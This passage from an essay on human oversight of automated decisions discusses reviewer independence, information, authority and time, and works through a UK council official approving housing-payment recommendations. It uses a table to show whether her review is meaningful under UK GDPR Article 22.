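Defenders of oversight reply that organisations often give reviewers an impossible job. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. He found that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect failures after using a system for a long time. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on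 relationships among the people around the system as well as on how an individual reviewer interacts with it.

The Joint Committee's standard gives two conditions for better review: information and independence. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough time to act on her judgement. A loan officer who sees only a score lacks information. If she always sees "refuse" before she opens the file, she may lack independence. If she needs her manager's approval for every override, she has little authority. A target of 20 files an hour could leave her too little time.

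These conditions are sensible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee good oversight. The heart-sound participants were free to reject the AI's answer and still did badly once the AI failed. How much a reviewer can add also depends on her role. Crick cites Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who point out that organisations put people into automated systems for different purposes, including correcting errors and justifying decisions. An official who can't tell a good risk score from a bad one may still notice a letter that the software didn't process.

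An organisation could test its reviewers by planting claims with known errors among the real ones and counting how many they catch. That would provide the kind of evidence Green wants, but unlike most defenders of the present rules, he would require it before the system went into use.

### An official who approves 60 recommendations an hour

Suppose an official at a UK council handles requests for emergency housing payments, which the council has discretion to grant or refuse. Software reads each request and recommends what to do. She approves one recommendation a minute.

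Her speed is suspicious, but it doesn't establish whether she is meaningfully involved. She might spend 20 seconds on each of the 50 simple requests that the software recommends paying, which takes just under 17 minutes. That leaves more than four minutes for each of the ten it recommends refusing. Under the ICO's approach, the refusals could involve meaningful human involvement even if the quick payments don't. If she spends a minute on every request and a typical refusal comes with 15 pages of documents, she can't be reading them.

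Her agreement with the software doesn't settle it either. If it is right 99% of the time, even a perfect reviewer would override it only once in every 100 minutes. These facts would reveal more:

| Question | Suggests a considered decision | Suggests a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| What does she see? | The request and its documents | A name and a recommendation |
| When does she form a view? | Before or while weighing the recommendation | Only if something looks odd |
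| Can she change the result? | Yes, on her own authority | Only with a manager's approval |
| What if she slows down? | Nothing, if the cases were hard | Her manager marks her down |
| How many planted errors does she catch? | Most of them | Hardly any |

A court may give some of these facts more weight than others. If the reviewer sees only a name and a recommendation, the other facts hardly matter, because she has nothing to review. If she has the documents but her manager wants 60 cases an hour, whether she catches the planted errors would show whether she manages to use the documents.

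If the answers mostly fall in the last column, the council is making solely automated decisions. It must provide the UK GDPR safeguards, and it may be breaking the law if the software uses claimants' health data without meeting the stricter conditions. A judge could also find that the council had fettered its discretion. A council in an EU country would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

If they mostly fall in the middle column, the safeguards in Article 22C no longer apply, but on Huq's argument the council must still know how reliable the software is for requests like these. The official could read every document carefully and still not know that the software often misjudges people with irregular incomes. Notifying her that she is responsible wouldn't give her that information, and the council is much better placed to find it out.
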